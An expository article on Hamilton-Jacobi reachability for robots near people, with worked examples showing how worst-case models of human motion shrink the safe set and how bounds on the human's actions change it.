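# Why worst-case models of human motion make Hamilton-Jacobi reachability too conservative, and what confidence-based bounds give up

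## What does Hamilton-Jacobi reachability compute, and where does the human enter?

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method in control theory for finding the situations from which a machine can still avoid an accident, whatever happens to it within stated limits. It treats avoidance as a game between two players with opposite aims, and descends from the differential games that the mathematician Rufus Isaacs developed in the mid-twentieth century to study pursuit and evasion. In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) proved that the solution of a single partial differential equation identifies the dangerous situations exactly, and they tested their solver on conflicts between aircraft. Much later work builds on their formulation.

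Roboticists have since applied the same mathematics to cars in traffic and other machines that move near people, treating the person as the opponent in the game. The resulting controllers avoid collisions but often hinder the robot. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) complained that such monitors intervene so much that the robot can hardly make progress. They do so because of how the equation represents the person.

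### A robot, a person and a failure set

Suppose that a wheeled robot and a pedestrian share a corridor. The *state* $x$ is a list of numbers that describes both of them well enough to predict their motion: positions, headings, perhaps speeds. Each agent also has a *control*, the quantity it can choose from moment to moment, such as an acceleration or a turn rate. Write $u_R$ for the robot's control and $u_H$ for the human's. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the state changes:

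$$\dot x = f(x, u_R, u_H), \qquad u_R \in U_R,\quad u_H \in U_H.$$

The action bounds $U_R$ and $U_H$ are the sets of controls that the computation allows each agent to use. The theory requires these sets to be closed and bounded, and it requires $f$ to vary smoothly enough with the state that a starting state and the two agents' control histories determine exactly one trajectory.

A collision depends on where the person stands relative to the robot and hardly ever on where the pair of them are in the building. Engineers therefore often pin the robot to the origin and track only the relative position and heading. Take two vehicles with constant speeds $v_R$ and $v_H$ that steer through turn rates $\omega_R$ and $\omega_H$. Let $x_1$ be the distance of the human's vehicle ahead of the robot, $x_2$ its distance to the side and $x_3$ the difference in heading. Then

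$$\dot x_1 = -v_R + v_H\cos x_3 + \omega_R x_2,\quad \dot x_2 = v_H\sin x_3 - \omega_R x_1,\quad \dot x_3 = \omega_H - \omega_R.$$

The terms $\omega_R x_2$ and $\omega_R x_1$ appear because the surroundings rotate relative to the robot when it turns. The state now needs three numbers instead of six. More realistic vehicle models need more dimensions. A version from the CMU Intent Lab, a robotics group, adds both speeds to the state, which gives it five. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues needed seven to capture how a real car slides and yaws (*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, 2019).

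The failure set $\mathcal L = \{x : l(x) \le 0\}$ consists of the states that count as a collision. The function $l$ is usually a signed distance, here $l(x) = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2} - r$, where $r$ is the smallest acceptable separation. Mitchell and colleagues set $r$ to five nautical miles for their aircraft.

A positive $l$ means only that no collision is happening now. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, notes that a robot can be well clear of an obstacle and yet be moving too fast, or pointed the wrong way, to miss it. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop. If it is 80 centimetres from the edge of the failure set and heading straight for it along a narrow corridor, it can no longer avoid a collision.

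### The backward reachable tube and its equation

The backward reachable tube, or unsafe set, collects all such doomed states. It contains every state from which a worst-case human can force a collision within a time horizon $T$ despite the robot's best response. Let the clock run from $-T$ to $0$, and let $\xi$ denote the trajectory that starts at $x$. Then

$$\mathcal B(T) = \{x : \exists \gamma\ \ \forall u_R(\cdot)\ \ \exists s \in [-T,0]\ \text{ with }\ \xi(s) \in \mathcal L\}.$$

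Here $\gamma$ is the human's *strategy*, a rule that maps the robot's control history to the human's. The safe set is everything outside $\mathcal B(T)$.

The phrase "exists $s$" distinguishes a tube from a reachable *set* in the narrow sense, which contains only the states that lead to a collision at exactly time zero. Under the narrower definition, a robot could count as safe even if it drove through the person, as long as it was clear of them by time zero. Mitchell and colleagues ruled this out in their proof by giving the pursuer an extra input that can freeze the motion once the state is inside the failure set.

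Membership of the tube is a yes-or-no matter, which is awkward to compute directly. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial, explain the way round it: replace the question of whether a collision happens with a score for how near the two agents come. The score of a trajectory is the smallest value of $l$ along it. The robot wants that number large, the human wants it small, and the value function is the result when both play as well as they can:

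$$V(x,t) = \inf_{\gamma}\ \sup_{u_R(\cdot)}\ \min_{s\in[t,0]} l(\xi(s)).$$

If $l$ is a distance in metres, $V$ is the margin, also in metres, that will remain at the closest approach. The tube is the region where no margin remains, $\mathcal B(T) = \{x : V(x,-T) \le 0\}$.

To compute $V$, start at the end. At time zero there is nothing left to play for, so $V(x,0) = l(x)$ everywhere. Now step back by a short interval $\delta$. The closest approach from here on is either the distance now or the closest approach after both agents have made one move, whichever is smaller:

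$$V(x,t-\delta) \approx \min\Big\{\,l(x),\ \max_{u_R}\min_{u_H} V\big(x+\delta f(x,u_R,u_H),\,t\big)\Big\}.$$

The right-hand side needs only values that the previous step has already produced. This is why the computation runs backward in time: the worth of a move depends on what can follow it, and at the start of the game nobody yet knows what can follow. As $\delta$ shrinks to zero the recursion becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality,

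$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + H(x,\nabla V),\ \ l(x) - V(x,t)\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,0)=l(x),$$

with the *Hamiltonian*

$$H(x,p) = \max_{u_R\in U_R}\ \min_{u_H\in U_H}\ p\cdot f(x,u_R,u_H).$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ points in the direction that increases the margin fastest, so $\nabla V\cdot f$ is the rate at which the margin changes as the state moves. The robot chooses its control to raise that rate, while the human chooses one to lower it. The time derivative $\partial V/\partial t$ accounts for the shrinking horizon. The term $l - V$ keeps the value from exceeding the present distance, since the closest approach over an interval cannot be larger than the distance at its start. Mitchell and colleagues obtained the same tube from a slightly different form of the equation, $\partial V/\partial t + \min\{0,H\} = 0$, in which the zero inside the minimum is again the freezing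 input.

The braking robot example can be checked by hand. Let $g$ be the gap to a person who stands still, $v$ the robot's approach speed and $a$ its strongest braking. Over any horizon long enough for the robot to stop, the value is $V = g - r - v^2/2a$. With a gap of 1.5 metres, $r$ at half a metre and the speeds above, $l$ is one metre but $V$ is zero, so the robot is on the boundary and must brake now. Extending the horizon does not change this value, because the closing gap lowers it at rate $v$ and full braking raises it at the same rate, giving $H = 0$. If the person can instead walk at up to $w$ in either direction, the minimum over $u_H$ subtracts $w$, the bound on the person's action. This is the only term through which the person enters. It makes $H = -w$, so each further step back in time lowers the value and enlarges the tube.

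Value functions usually have creases, such as the line where swerving left and swerving right are equally good, and they have no gradient there. Isaacs found the right equations by intuition, but *Differential Hybrid Games* (2015) recounts that mathematicians could justify them only decades later, using a type of weak solution (the *viscosity solution*) that allows creases.

### The person in the place of the wind

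In an ordinary control problem, the second input of $f$ is a disturbance, and the usual example is wind. Leung and colleagues introduce the theory with a robot, its controls and the wind, then replace the wind with the other driver's steering and acceleration without changing the rest of the mathematics.

The meaning and size of the disturbance both vary a good deal. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) simulates a small car travelling at 0.3 metres per second, with velocity disturbances of at most 0.03 metres per second, a tenth of the car's speed. Leung and colleagues instead treated the human's car as the disturbance and gave it the same power, steering and friction limits as the robot's car, so it can cancel nearly everything the robot does.

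Bansal and colleagues explain that the analysis models a disturbance as an adversary because one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for whatever the robot chose. For wind, the adversary is only a figure of speech. When the disturbance is a pedestrian, the same minimum over $U_H$ amounts to a strange model of behaviour, in which a person always takes the action most likely to cause a collision and can make any movement the human body is capable of. $U_H$ contains no destination, preferred walking speed or memory of the last ten seconds, so someone who has walked in a straight line for a minute is as free to lunge sideways as anyone else. The modelled control may even jump between extremes from one instant to the next. Mitchell and colleagues themselves warned that this freedom could be excessively pessimistic for quantities that in reality vary slowly.

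They tested the method on about 1,600 examples from the air traffic centre responsible for northern California and Nevada, with speeds and turn rates drawn from traffic records for each aircraft. It caught every potential conflict and, despite its pessimism, raised only three false alarms. But airliners at cruising height stay miles apart and turn slowly, whereas pedestrians pass each other at arm's length and can change direction within a step, so these results are weak evidence of how the method would perform around pedestrians.

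A cruder way to guard against a person leaves the robot's reactions out altogether. The forward reachable set contains the states that a human could occupy at a future time $t$, computed without regard to how the robot responds:

$$\mathcal F_H(t) = \{y : \text{some } u_H(\cdot) \text{ within } U_H \text{ takes the person from } x_H \text{ to } y \text{ in time } t\}.$$

The forward reachable set of a pedestrian who can walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second is a disc with a radius of 3 metres after two seconds. The robot then plans a path that stays outside this set. The set's definition does not include the robot's control $u_R$, which is the main reason the backward computation is usually less conservative.

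### Who moves with what information

A game also needs a rule about what each player knows, and Mitchell and colleagues considered four. Under an *open-loop* rule, both players commit to their whole future in advance, which is unrealistic for players with sensors. Under *state feedback*, each player reacts to the current state, which is realistic but hard to turn into a differential equation. An *anticipative* opponent would see the robot's entire future control, which no pedestrian can do. They chose *non-anticipative strategies*, which let the human respond to the robot's control up to and including the present instant, but no later. Formally, if two robot controls agree until time $s$, the human's responses to them must also agree until time $s$.

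This gives the human slightly more than state feedback, because the human also sees the robot's current input when choosing. The advantage is deliberate, since an unsafe set that is a little too large only makes the robot more cautious than necessary, while one that is too small no longer guarantees safety. The definition also resolves an inconsistency in the literature, where some papers write the tube as "for every robot control there is a human control" and others reverse the order. If these statements are read literally as being about whole control histories, the first lets the human know the robot's future inputs, and the second makes the human commit to a control history without seeing any of the robot's inputs. The strategy $\gamma$ lies between the two, because the human can respond to the robot's current input but not to its future ones.

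For most pairs of moving bodies the extra information turns out to be worthless. Suppose that the two controls enter the dynamics in separate terms, $f = f_0(x) + f_1(x,u_R) + f_2(x,u_H)$. The Hamiltonian then splits:

$$H = p\cdot f_0(x) + \max_{u_R} p\cdot f_1(x,u_R) + \min_{u_H} p\cdot f_2(x,u_H).$$

The human's best choice no longer involves $u_R$, so seeing $u_R$ first does not help, and the maximum and minimum can be swapped. *Isaacs' condition* is that this swap is possible for every state and every vector $p$. The two steered vehicles satisfy it. If each can turn at up to $\bar\omega_R$ and $\bar\omega_H$ in either direction, the controls contribute $\bar\omega_R\,|p_1x_2 - p_2x_1 - p_3|$ for the robot and $-\bar\omega_H\,|p_3|$ for the human. Each vehicle turns as hard as it can, in a direction that depends on the sign of the expression inside its absolute value.

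The condition fails when one agent's control changes the effect of the other's. Let $\dot x = u_R u_H$ with both controls equal to $1$ or $-1$, as if the person could reverse the robot's steering. Whoever chooses second decides the outcome, and the Hamiltonian is $-|p|$ or $+|p|$ depending on the order. Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix (2012), in *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions*, showed that such a game still has a well-defined value if both players may randomise. Randomisation is not needed for a robot and a pedestrian who each move only their own body.

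### From value function to safety filter

The value function contains an avoiding action as well as a verdict. At any state the best one is

$$u_R^*(x) = \arg\max_{u_R}\ \min_{u_H}\ \nabla V\cdot f(x,u_R,u_H).$$

A safety filter lets the robot's ordinary planner drive while $V$ is positive. When $V$ reaches zero, the filter replaces the planner's command with $u_R^*$, which keeps the margin from shrinking whatever control in $U_H$ the human uses. Engineers call this filter *least restrictive* because it overrides the planner only at the last moment when intervention still works. They commonly use a value function that has stopped changing as the horizon lengthens, so the filter doesn't need to track time.

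Sudden full-force evasion is unpleasant in traffic and overrides what the planner was trying to do. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes a gentler rule for the boundary, which is to use the control closest to the planner's among those that keep $V$ from falling. Leung and colleagues had earlier built a similar idea into a full-size car. Their trajectory tracker ran 100 times a second. Once $V$ fell below a small buffer, it was limited to controls that satisfy $\min_{u_H}\nabla V\cdot f \ge 0$, but it still followed the planned path as closely as that constraint allowed.

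### The guarantee and its premises

Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) state the underlying result, under weak technical assumptions, in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. Applied here, it means that if $V(x,-T) > 0$, then for every non-anticipative strategy the human might use within $U_H$, the robot has a control that keeps the pair out of the failure set for the whole horizon. If $V(x,-T) < 0$, some human strategy forces the pair into the failure set whatever control the robot uses. Neither statement involves probability. A negative value means only that a sufficiently capable and hostile pedestrian could cause a crash, so it does not predict a crash with a real one.

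The guarantee is strong because it rests on strong assumptions. The dynamics $f$ must correctly describe how both agents move, and worn tyres or a wet floor can make them inaccurate. The action bounds must contain everything the person actually does. If $U_H$ stops at 2 metres per second and a child runs at 3, the guarantee doesn't apply. Sensing must also be accurate, and Tian and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot always knows the state of both agents.

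The numerical solution also has to be accurate. The solver of Mitchell and colleagues is designed to approximate the tube as closely as possible, not to err on the safe side, so the computed boundary can fall on either side of the true one. On a two-vehicle game with a known exact answer, the boundary was off by less than 3 percent of a grid cell on average and by about one cell at worst. These errors are small, but they mean that a state just outside the computed tube may be unsafe.

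The guarantee also depends on the time horizon and on how often the controller updates. When the human's vehicle is no faster or stronger than the robot's, Leung and colleagues could extend the horizon until the tube stopped changing. Otherwise, the guarantee may cover only the chosen $T$ seconds. The theory assumes that the filter can act the instant $V$ reaches zero, but real controllers update at intervals. Borquez tested intervals of up to 0.4 seconds, in which the simulated car covers 12 centimetres, more than half the width of the obstacles it had to avoid. The car can therefore move from a safe state into the tube between two updates. The remedy is to switch on the filter at the edge of a slightly larger set, which contains the states from which the car could enter the tube within one interval if its planner and the disturbance both drove it towards a collision.

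### What the computation costs

The standard solvers store $V$ on a grid over the whole state space, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues could work interactively with one to three dimensions and found four or five slow but feasible. Graphics processors have since made the solvers much faster. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve a three-dimensional pursuit game with 51 points per axis in about 9 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card. A four-dimensional game takes 16 milliseconds with a coarse 31 points per axis and 0.22 seconds with 51. They acknowledge that the exponential growth remains. At 51 points per axis, the seven-dimensional car model of Leung and colleagues would need nearly 900 billion grid points, which would take up about 3.6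 terabytes in single precision.

Leung and colleagues solved their problem in advance and stored the solution in a table for the car to look up while driving. Such a table is valid for only one choice of $U_H$, because changing the set of actions the person might take changes the Hamiltonian. Fast solvers therefore matter most for robots that adjust the human's action bounds while operating. Neural networks can approximate value functions in higher dimensions, and Derajić reports results for systems with up to 13 state variables. But a learned value function does not automatically keep the safety guarantee, because a network error near $V = 0$ can make an unsafe state appear safe.

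## Why does the unsafe set grow until little or nothing is safe?

The size of the unsafe set depends on how the person's action bounds compare with the robot's, how long the horizon is, and how much room the robot has to retreat. A faster or more accurate solver does not make the set smaller. Games simple enough to solve by hand show the effect of each factor.

### A person who can outrun the robot

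Let the robot and the person each choose a velocity in any direction, up to top speeds $v_R$ and $v_H$, and let them change it instantly. They collide when the distance between them falls to $R$. In relative coordinates the state is $z = x_H - x_R$, with

$$\dot z = u_H - u_R, \qquad l(z) = |z| - R.$$

The gradient of $l$ is the unit vector that points from the robot to the person. The robot does best to move directly away, which adds $v_R$ to the rate at which the distance changes. The worst-case human walks straight at the robot, which subtracts $v_H$. The Hamiltonian is therefore $v_R - v_H$ at every state outside the failure set, and each step back in time changes the value by the same amount everywhere:

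$$V(z,-T) = |z| - R - \max(0,\ v_H - v_R)\,T.$$

The robot is unsafe anywhere within a distance $R + \max(0, v_H - v_R)\,T$ of the person, where $R$ is the collision radius and $T$ is the time horizon. If the robot is at least as fast as the person ($v_R \ge v_H$), this distance is $R$ for any horizon. If the robot is slower, the distance grows linearly with $T$, without limit.

This growth is severe with realistic numbers. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) planned flights for a small quadcopter in a room where a person was walking on a floor 3.66 metres by 3.66 metres. The quadcopter moved at up to 0.25 metres per second and the person at about 1 metre per second. A collision meant the quadcopter was within a square of side 0.3 metres centred on the person, at any height, so it could not escape by flying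 over them. They predicted the person's path probabilistically and limited the collision probability to 1 percent, instead of assuming a worst-case pursuer, but their figures also suit the speed game, with $R = 0.15$ metres.

The unsafe radius then grows by 75 centimetres for every second of horizon. If the person stands in the middle of the room, a two-second horizon makes 64 percent of the floor unsafe, and a horizon of 3.3 seconds makes all of it unsafe. The two agents can be at most 5.18 metres apart, in opposite corners. The unsafe radius reaches that distance at

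$$T = \frac{5.18 - 0.15}{1 - 0.25} \approx 6.7 \text{ seconds},$$

and beyond this horizon no pair of positions in the room is safe.

Even 6.7 seconds is too long, because the formula allows the robot to back away through walls. A person walking from one corner reaches a quadcopter parked in the opposite corner after 5 seconds. But the quadcopter in the study could fly at 0.25 metres per second along each axis at once, or about 0.35 metres per second diagonally. Using that speed in the formula raises the limit to only 7.8 seconds.

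A shorter horizon shrinks the unsafe set but also shortens the guarantee. With $T = 1$ second the unsafe radius is only 0.9 metres, which leaves plenty of safe floor, but the guarantee covers only that second, and the theory does not guarantee that the robot can renew it. If the robot is just outside the one-second unsafe set and the person heads straight for it, half a second later the robot has only half a second of guarantee left. The quadcopter needs almost 15 seconds to cross the room, and a horizon long enough to cover the crossing leaves none of the room safe.

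The forward reachable set also grows until little or nothing is safe, and it does so sooner because it expands at the person's full speed of 1 metre per second. Leung and colleagues note that planners that use forward sets keep the horizon short and recompute often, because over longer horizons the set can grow until the robot has no path left.

### Vehicles that choose acceleration

Cars and heavy robots can't change velocity instantly. Suppose instead that two vehicles on a straight line choose their accelerations. Let $g$ be the gap that remains before a collision, so that $g = 0$ is the edge of the failure set, and let $c$ be the closing speed. The robot can accelerate away from the human's vehicle at up to $a$, and the human can accelerate towards the robot at up to $b$. After a time $s$ the gap is

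$$g(s) = g - cs + \int_0^s (s-\tau)\,\big(u_R(\tau) - u_H(\tau)\big)\,d\tau.$$

The factor $s - \tau$ is never negative. Full acceleration away therefore gives the robot the largest possible gap at every later moment, and full acceleration towards the robot gives the smallest. With both agents at their limits,

$$g(s) = g - cs + \tfrac12 (a-b)s^2.$$

If $a > b$, the vehicles stop closing after $c/(a-b)$ seconds, and the gap is smallest at that moment. A closing state is unsafe over a long horizon when

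$$g \le \frac{c^2}{2(a-b)}.$$

With $b = 0$ this is the ordinary braking distance. Any acceleration by the human reduces the robot's effective braking deceleration by the same amount. For a robot that can brake at 8 metres per second squared and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the unsafe gaps are as follows.

| Human limit $b$ (m/s²) | Unsafe gap, long horizon | Time to closest approach | Unsafe gap, 2-second horizon |
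|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25 m | 1.25 s | 6.25 m |
| 1 | 7.1 m | 1.4 s | 7.1 m |
| 4 | 12.5 m | 2.5 s | 12 m |
| 6 | 25 m | 5 s | 16 m |
| 7.5 | 100 m | 20 s | 19 m |
| 8 | every gap | none | 20 m |
| 9 | every gap | none | 22 m |

Raising $b$ from 0 to 1 metre per second squared adds less than a metre to the unsafe gap, while raising it from 6 to 7.5 adds 75 metres. The gap increases with $b$ at the rate $c^2/(2(a-b)^2)$, which grows without bound as $b$ approaches $a$. A small cut in $b$ therefore shrinks the gap most when the two vehicles are closely matched, which is one attraction of lowering $b$ based on observed behaviour.

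When $b = a$, the human can cancel everything the robot does, so the closing speed never falls. Every state in which the vehicles are closing is therefore unsafe at any distance, with a collision after $g/c$ seconds. States in which the gap is constant or growing remain safe when $b = a$, but they too become unsafe when $b > a$. For example, if $b = 9$, $a = 8$, and the vehicles start 100 metres apart and separating at 10 metres per second, the worst-case human still forces a collision after 27 seconds.

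The two-second column is much milder only because it leaves out what happens after two seconds. With $b = 7.5$, a gap of 19.5 metres counts as safe, yet when the two seconds end, the robot can be half a metre from a collision and still closing at 9 metres per second.

Speed limits change the long-horizon results considerably. In the row for $b = 7.5$, the worst case takes 20 seconds, during which the robot's velocity would change by 160 metres per second and the human's by 150. No road vehicle can do that. Suppose that the human is chasing the robot from behind, that both vehicles have the same top speed $w$, and that they start at speeds $h_0$ and $r_0$ with $h_0 > r_0$. While it accelerates, the robot covers $(w-r_0)^2/2a$ less ground than it would have covered at top speed throughout. The human's vehicle falls short by $(w-h_0)^2/2b$. For $b \ge a$, the gap therefore shrinks in total by

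$$\frac{(w-r_0)^2}{2a} - \frac{(w-h_0)^2}{2b}.$$

With a top speed of 30 metres per second and starting speeds of 20 and 10, the smallest safe gap is 18.75 metres at $b = 8$, where every gap was unsafe before. It rises to 20 metres at $b = 10$, and would be only 25 metres if the human could accelerate without limit.

But if the human's top speed is 31 m/s and the robot's is 30 m/s, the gap keeps shrinking by a metre every second after both reach top speed, and over a long enough horizon every state becomes unsafe again. Acceleration affects how large the unsafe set becomes early on, while top speed determines whether it ever stops growing. Head-on encounters are harder still, since the robot would have to reverse as fast as the other vehicle can drive forward.

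Leung and colleagues' example of two evenly matched cars fits this pattern. The unsafe set appeared to stop growing even though the model let the human's car instantly change the curvature of its path, which the robot's car could not do.

### Two people in a corridor

In the speed game a robot that is as fast as the person can always retreat, provided that nothing is behind it. Put such a robot in a corridor too narrow for it to pass anyone, with one person on each side. Call the two gaps $g_1$ and $g_2$. When the robot moves, it adds to one gap exactly what it takes from the other, so only the people change the total. If both walk towards the robot, $g_1 + g_2$ falls at $2v_H$, and they can force a collision within

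$$\frac{g_1 + g_2}{2v_H}.$$

With 9 metres of free space in total and people who walk at 1 metre per second, this takes at most 4.5 seconds. The formula does not include the robot's speed, so even a robot that could move at 100 metres per second would be trapped.

Each person alone is easy to avoid, and the unsafe set computed for either one is no larger than the failure set. In this corridor, the union of those two sets would include only the places within contact distance of a person. It would leave out the rest of the space between the two people, where the robot cannot avoid a collision.

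The joint game has $l = \min(l_1, l_2)$, but its value $V$ can be lower than both pairwise values, $V_1$ and $V_2$. Mitchell (2020), in *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution*, warns of the same problem with vehicles, where several pursuers may coordinate and herd the evader in ways that checking one pair at a time would miss. A safety filter that checks pedestrians one at a time can therefore be very conservative about each of them and still underestimate the danger from the crowd.

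Solving the joint game fixes that error, but two pursuing vehicles need six state variables, so a grid with 51 points per axis would have nearly 18 billion points. The joint game also assumes that two strangers cooperate perfectly to trap a robot, which is more hostile than the worst case for either one alone.

A wall can take the place of the second person. In a dead end, one person walking towards the robot shrinks the free space at $v_H$, half as fast as two people would. Li, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, computed one value function for a robot car and a human-driven car, and another for the robot car and the curb. This keeps the computation manageable, but as in the corridor, a car between an approaching vehicle and a curb could pass both checks and still have no way out.

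### The lion and the man

A robot can avoid a person more easily in a room than in a corridor because it may be able to slip past them. Whether equal speed is enough to stay away indefinitely is an old mathematical problem, posed by Richard Rado. In his version, a lion tries to catch a man inside a closed disc that neither can leave. Each is a single point, and both have the same top speed.

*Lion and Man* (Bollobás, Leader and Walters, 2009) describes the solution that mathematicians first believed. The lion starts at the centre and stays on the radius through the man's position. If the man runs around the edge, the lion catches him by the time he has covered a quarter of the circle, because the lion's path is a semicircle of half the radius, which is as long as that quarter.

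In 1952 Abram Besicovitch showed that the man should not stay at the edge. He should run in a series of straight dashes instead. Before each dash he looks at the line through himself and the centre of the disc, and he runs at right angles to it, into the half of the disc that does not contain the lion. The lion starts on the line or beyond it, so it has further to go than the man to any point on his path and cannot catch him during that dash. If the $i$-th dash has length $t_i$, Pythagoras gives his distance $r_i$ from the centre:

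$$r_{i+1}^2 = r_i^2 + t_i^2.$$

Let $t_i$ be proportional to $1/i$. The total length of the dashes is then infinite, so the man runs forever, but the sum of their squared lengths is finite, so he never leaves the disc if the dashes are short enough.

Besicovitch's strategy wouldn't keep a robot safe, because the man avoids exact contact but can't keep any fixed distance from the lion. Suppose the lion stays on the man's radius, as before. If the man runs sideways, the lion has a shorter arc to cover and uses its spare speed to move outward. If he runs inward, he gets closer to the lion. He can keep the gap constant only by running straight outward, and he can't do that for long before he reaches the edge of the disc.

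Alonso, Goldstein and Reingold (1992), in *Lion and Man: Upper and Lower Bounds*, studied how quickly the lion can get within a given distance. For a disc of radius $\rho$, a common speed $v$ and a capture distance $R$, *Bearing-Only Pursuit*, a later robotics paper, gives their result as a time of order

$$\frac{\rho}{v}\log\frac{\rho}{R}.$$

Halving the capture distance adds only a fixed amount to this bound. The closest approach the man can guarantee over unlimited time is zero, so the long-horizon value function is $-R$ everywhere in the arena, and no state is safe for any positive collision radius.

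The result also does not depend on inhumanly fast reflexes. Bollobás and colleagues analyse a version in which the players take turns to move, each for a short time $\varepsilon$. The closest distance between the players differs from that in continuous play by at most the distance a player covers in one turn. For a person who walks at 1 metre per second and adjusts course every fifth of a second, that is 20 centimetres.

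Most other variants are worse for the robot. Bollobás and colleagues report that Hallard Croft proved the lion can catch the man if and only if there is a limit on how sharply the man's path can bend, as there is for any car. Croft also showed that two lions can catch a man in a disc even when he can turn freely. In *Smarter Lions*, Zhou, Shewchuk and colleagues extend cooperative pursuit to arenas with curved boundaries and propose an algorithm for two pursuers no faster than the evader.

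### Two aircraft with open sky

The aircraft game of Mitchell and colleagues also gives both players the same speed and turning limit, but it has no walls. The unsafe set grows at first and then stops. Mitchell (2004), in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*, reports that it stops growing after about 2.6 time units for a collision radius of 5, speeds of 5 and turn rates of up to 1. If the lengths are in nautical miles and the aircraft fly at 480 knots, a time unit is 37.5 seconds, the maximum turn rate is about 1.5 degrees per second, and the growth stops after just over a minute and a half.

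Aircraft on parallel headings give a simple reason why some states stay safe forever. Suppose that the evader copies every turn the pursuer makes. The headings stay equal, and with a common turn rate $\omega$ the relative motion reduces to

$$\dot x_1 = \omega x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -\omega x_1.$$

These equations describe rotation about the evader, which leaves the distance between the aircraft unchanged. The pursuer can therefore never get closer. From other headings it can get closer while the evader turns, but only by a limited amount.

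Merz had already worked out the optimal play by hand in *The game of two identical cars* (1972), and Mitchell and colleagues adapted his solution to test the accuracy of their solver. In 2020 Mitchell reported that one step of the 2005 proof was circular, and that an earlier version in his doctoral thesis works with a slightly weaker claim.

Even after it stops growing, the unsafe set can be much larger than the failure set. In Mitchell's 2020 version, where both vehicles have a turning radius of 1 and the collision radius is 0.5, the unsafe set extends about 2.9 units ahead of the evader when the two meet head-on. Scaled up to vehicles with a turning radius of 5 metres, that is more than 14 metres. The evader also needs clear space to turn. An airliner usually has this, but a car beside a wall may not, and the set computed for open space would then be too small.

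A *robust controlled invariant set* is a region in which the robot can remain indefinitely, whatever the human does. For one to exist outside the failure set, the robot needs a response that stops the distance between them from shrinking, and enough free space to keep using it. The quadcopter has no such response because the person is faster. The man in the disc can match the lion's speed but runs out of room. In either case, a short horizon can make the unsafe set look small, but only because it leaves out later collisions.

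An invariant region may still be little use if it excludes the places where the robot has to work. Li and colleagues gave their two cars equal acceleration and turning ability and computed the unsafe set until it stopped changing, but they warned that in crowded traffic a worst-case set can be so conservative that "the robot car can hardly operate normally". The largest set they compared came from assuming that the human's car could do anything within its physical limits.

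Designers have few ways to shrink the unsafe set. A faster robot does more damage when something goes wrong, the walls of a building are fixed, and a shorter horizon gives a shorter guarantee. The remaining option is to tighten the bounds on the human's actions, but a wrong guess can be dangerous. In the braking example, a gap of 15 metres is safe if $b$ is 4, but 85 metres too short if $b$ turns out to be 7.5.

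## How much of the conservatism comes from each part of the worst-case assumption?

Tighter bounds on the human's actions address only one part of the worst-case assumption. The worst-case human can make any movement that a body or car is capable of, tries to cause a collision, and can change action at any instant. If there are several people, they work together. Some methods also make the pessimistic assumption that the robot will carry out its current plan whatever the person does next. Designers can drop some of these assumptions and keep others, and the effect on conservatism varies widely.

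*Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) represents the human's assumed hostility as the minimum over $u_H$ in the Hamiltonian, and the human's assumed physical capability as the set $U_H$. Changing either one defines a new game that the same kind of solver can handle.

### One encounter under different assumptions

The two vehicles from the braking example are closing at 10 metres per second. The robot can accelerate away at 8 metres per second squared, and the human can accelerate towards it at 6. As before, neither has a top speed and the horizon is long. The gap at which the robot can no longer escape depends heavily on the model of the human.

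| Modelled human | Unsafe gap |
|---|---|
| Hostile, full 6 m/s² at once | 25 m |
| Hostile, takes 1 second to build up to 6 m/s² | 13.3 m |
| Hostile, limited to 3 m/s² | 10 m |
| Keeps a constant speed | 6.3 m |
| Helpful, accelerates away at 6 m/s² | 3.6 m |

Halving the human's capability cuts the gap by more than half. Real limits also depend on the situation, since a fast car cannot turn as sharply as a slow one. Leung and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with hand-picked limits that reduce each car's steering to a fifth at top speed, which noticeably changes the unsafe set. *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (2022) proposes learning such limits from driving data, so that the set of controls at each state fits the relevant data as tightly as possible.

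Assuming the human is hostile adds even more conservatism. If the human keeps a constant speed instead, the unsafe gap falls to the ordinary braking distance, and a helpful human reduces it further. A powerful car enlarges the unsafe set when its driver is hostile but shrinks it when the driver is helpful.

Assuming that people mean no harm does not shrink the unsafe set. The guarantee has to cover the most harmful action in $U_H$ whatever the motive, just as it has to cover the most harmful wind, so someone looking at a phone produces the same unsafe set as an enemy with the same action bounds. To get a smaller set, the designer must either rule out some actions or accept a probability of safety instead of a guarantee.

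Assuming that the human can change action at any instant adds more conservatism than one might expect. A human who needs a second to build up to full acceleration has 3 metres per second less closing speed than one who reaches it at once, and this nearly halves the unsafe gap. Modelling this delay makes the computation harder, because the human's current acceleration becomes part of the state. It would also help less with pedestrians, who can change direction within a step.

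Coordination requires more than one person, and in tight spaces people can trap a robot without it. The two people in the earlier corridor only had to walk straight at the robot. Wang, Leung and Pavone (2020), in *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions*, describe a motorway version in which other cars box in a robot car. One driver swerving is then enough, as long as the others hold their places.

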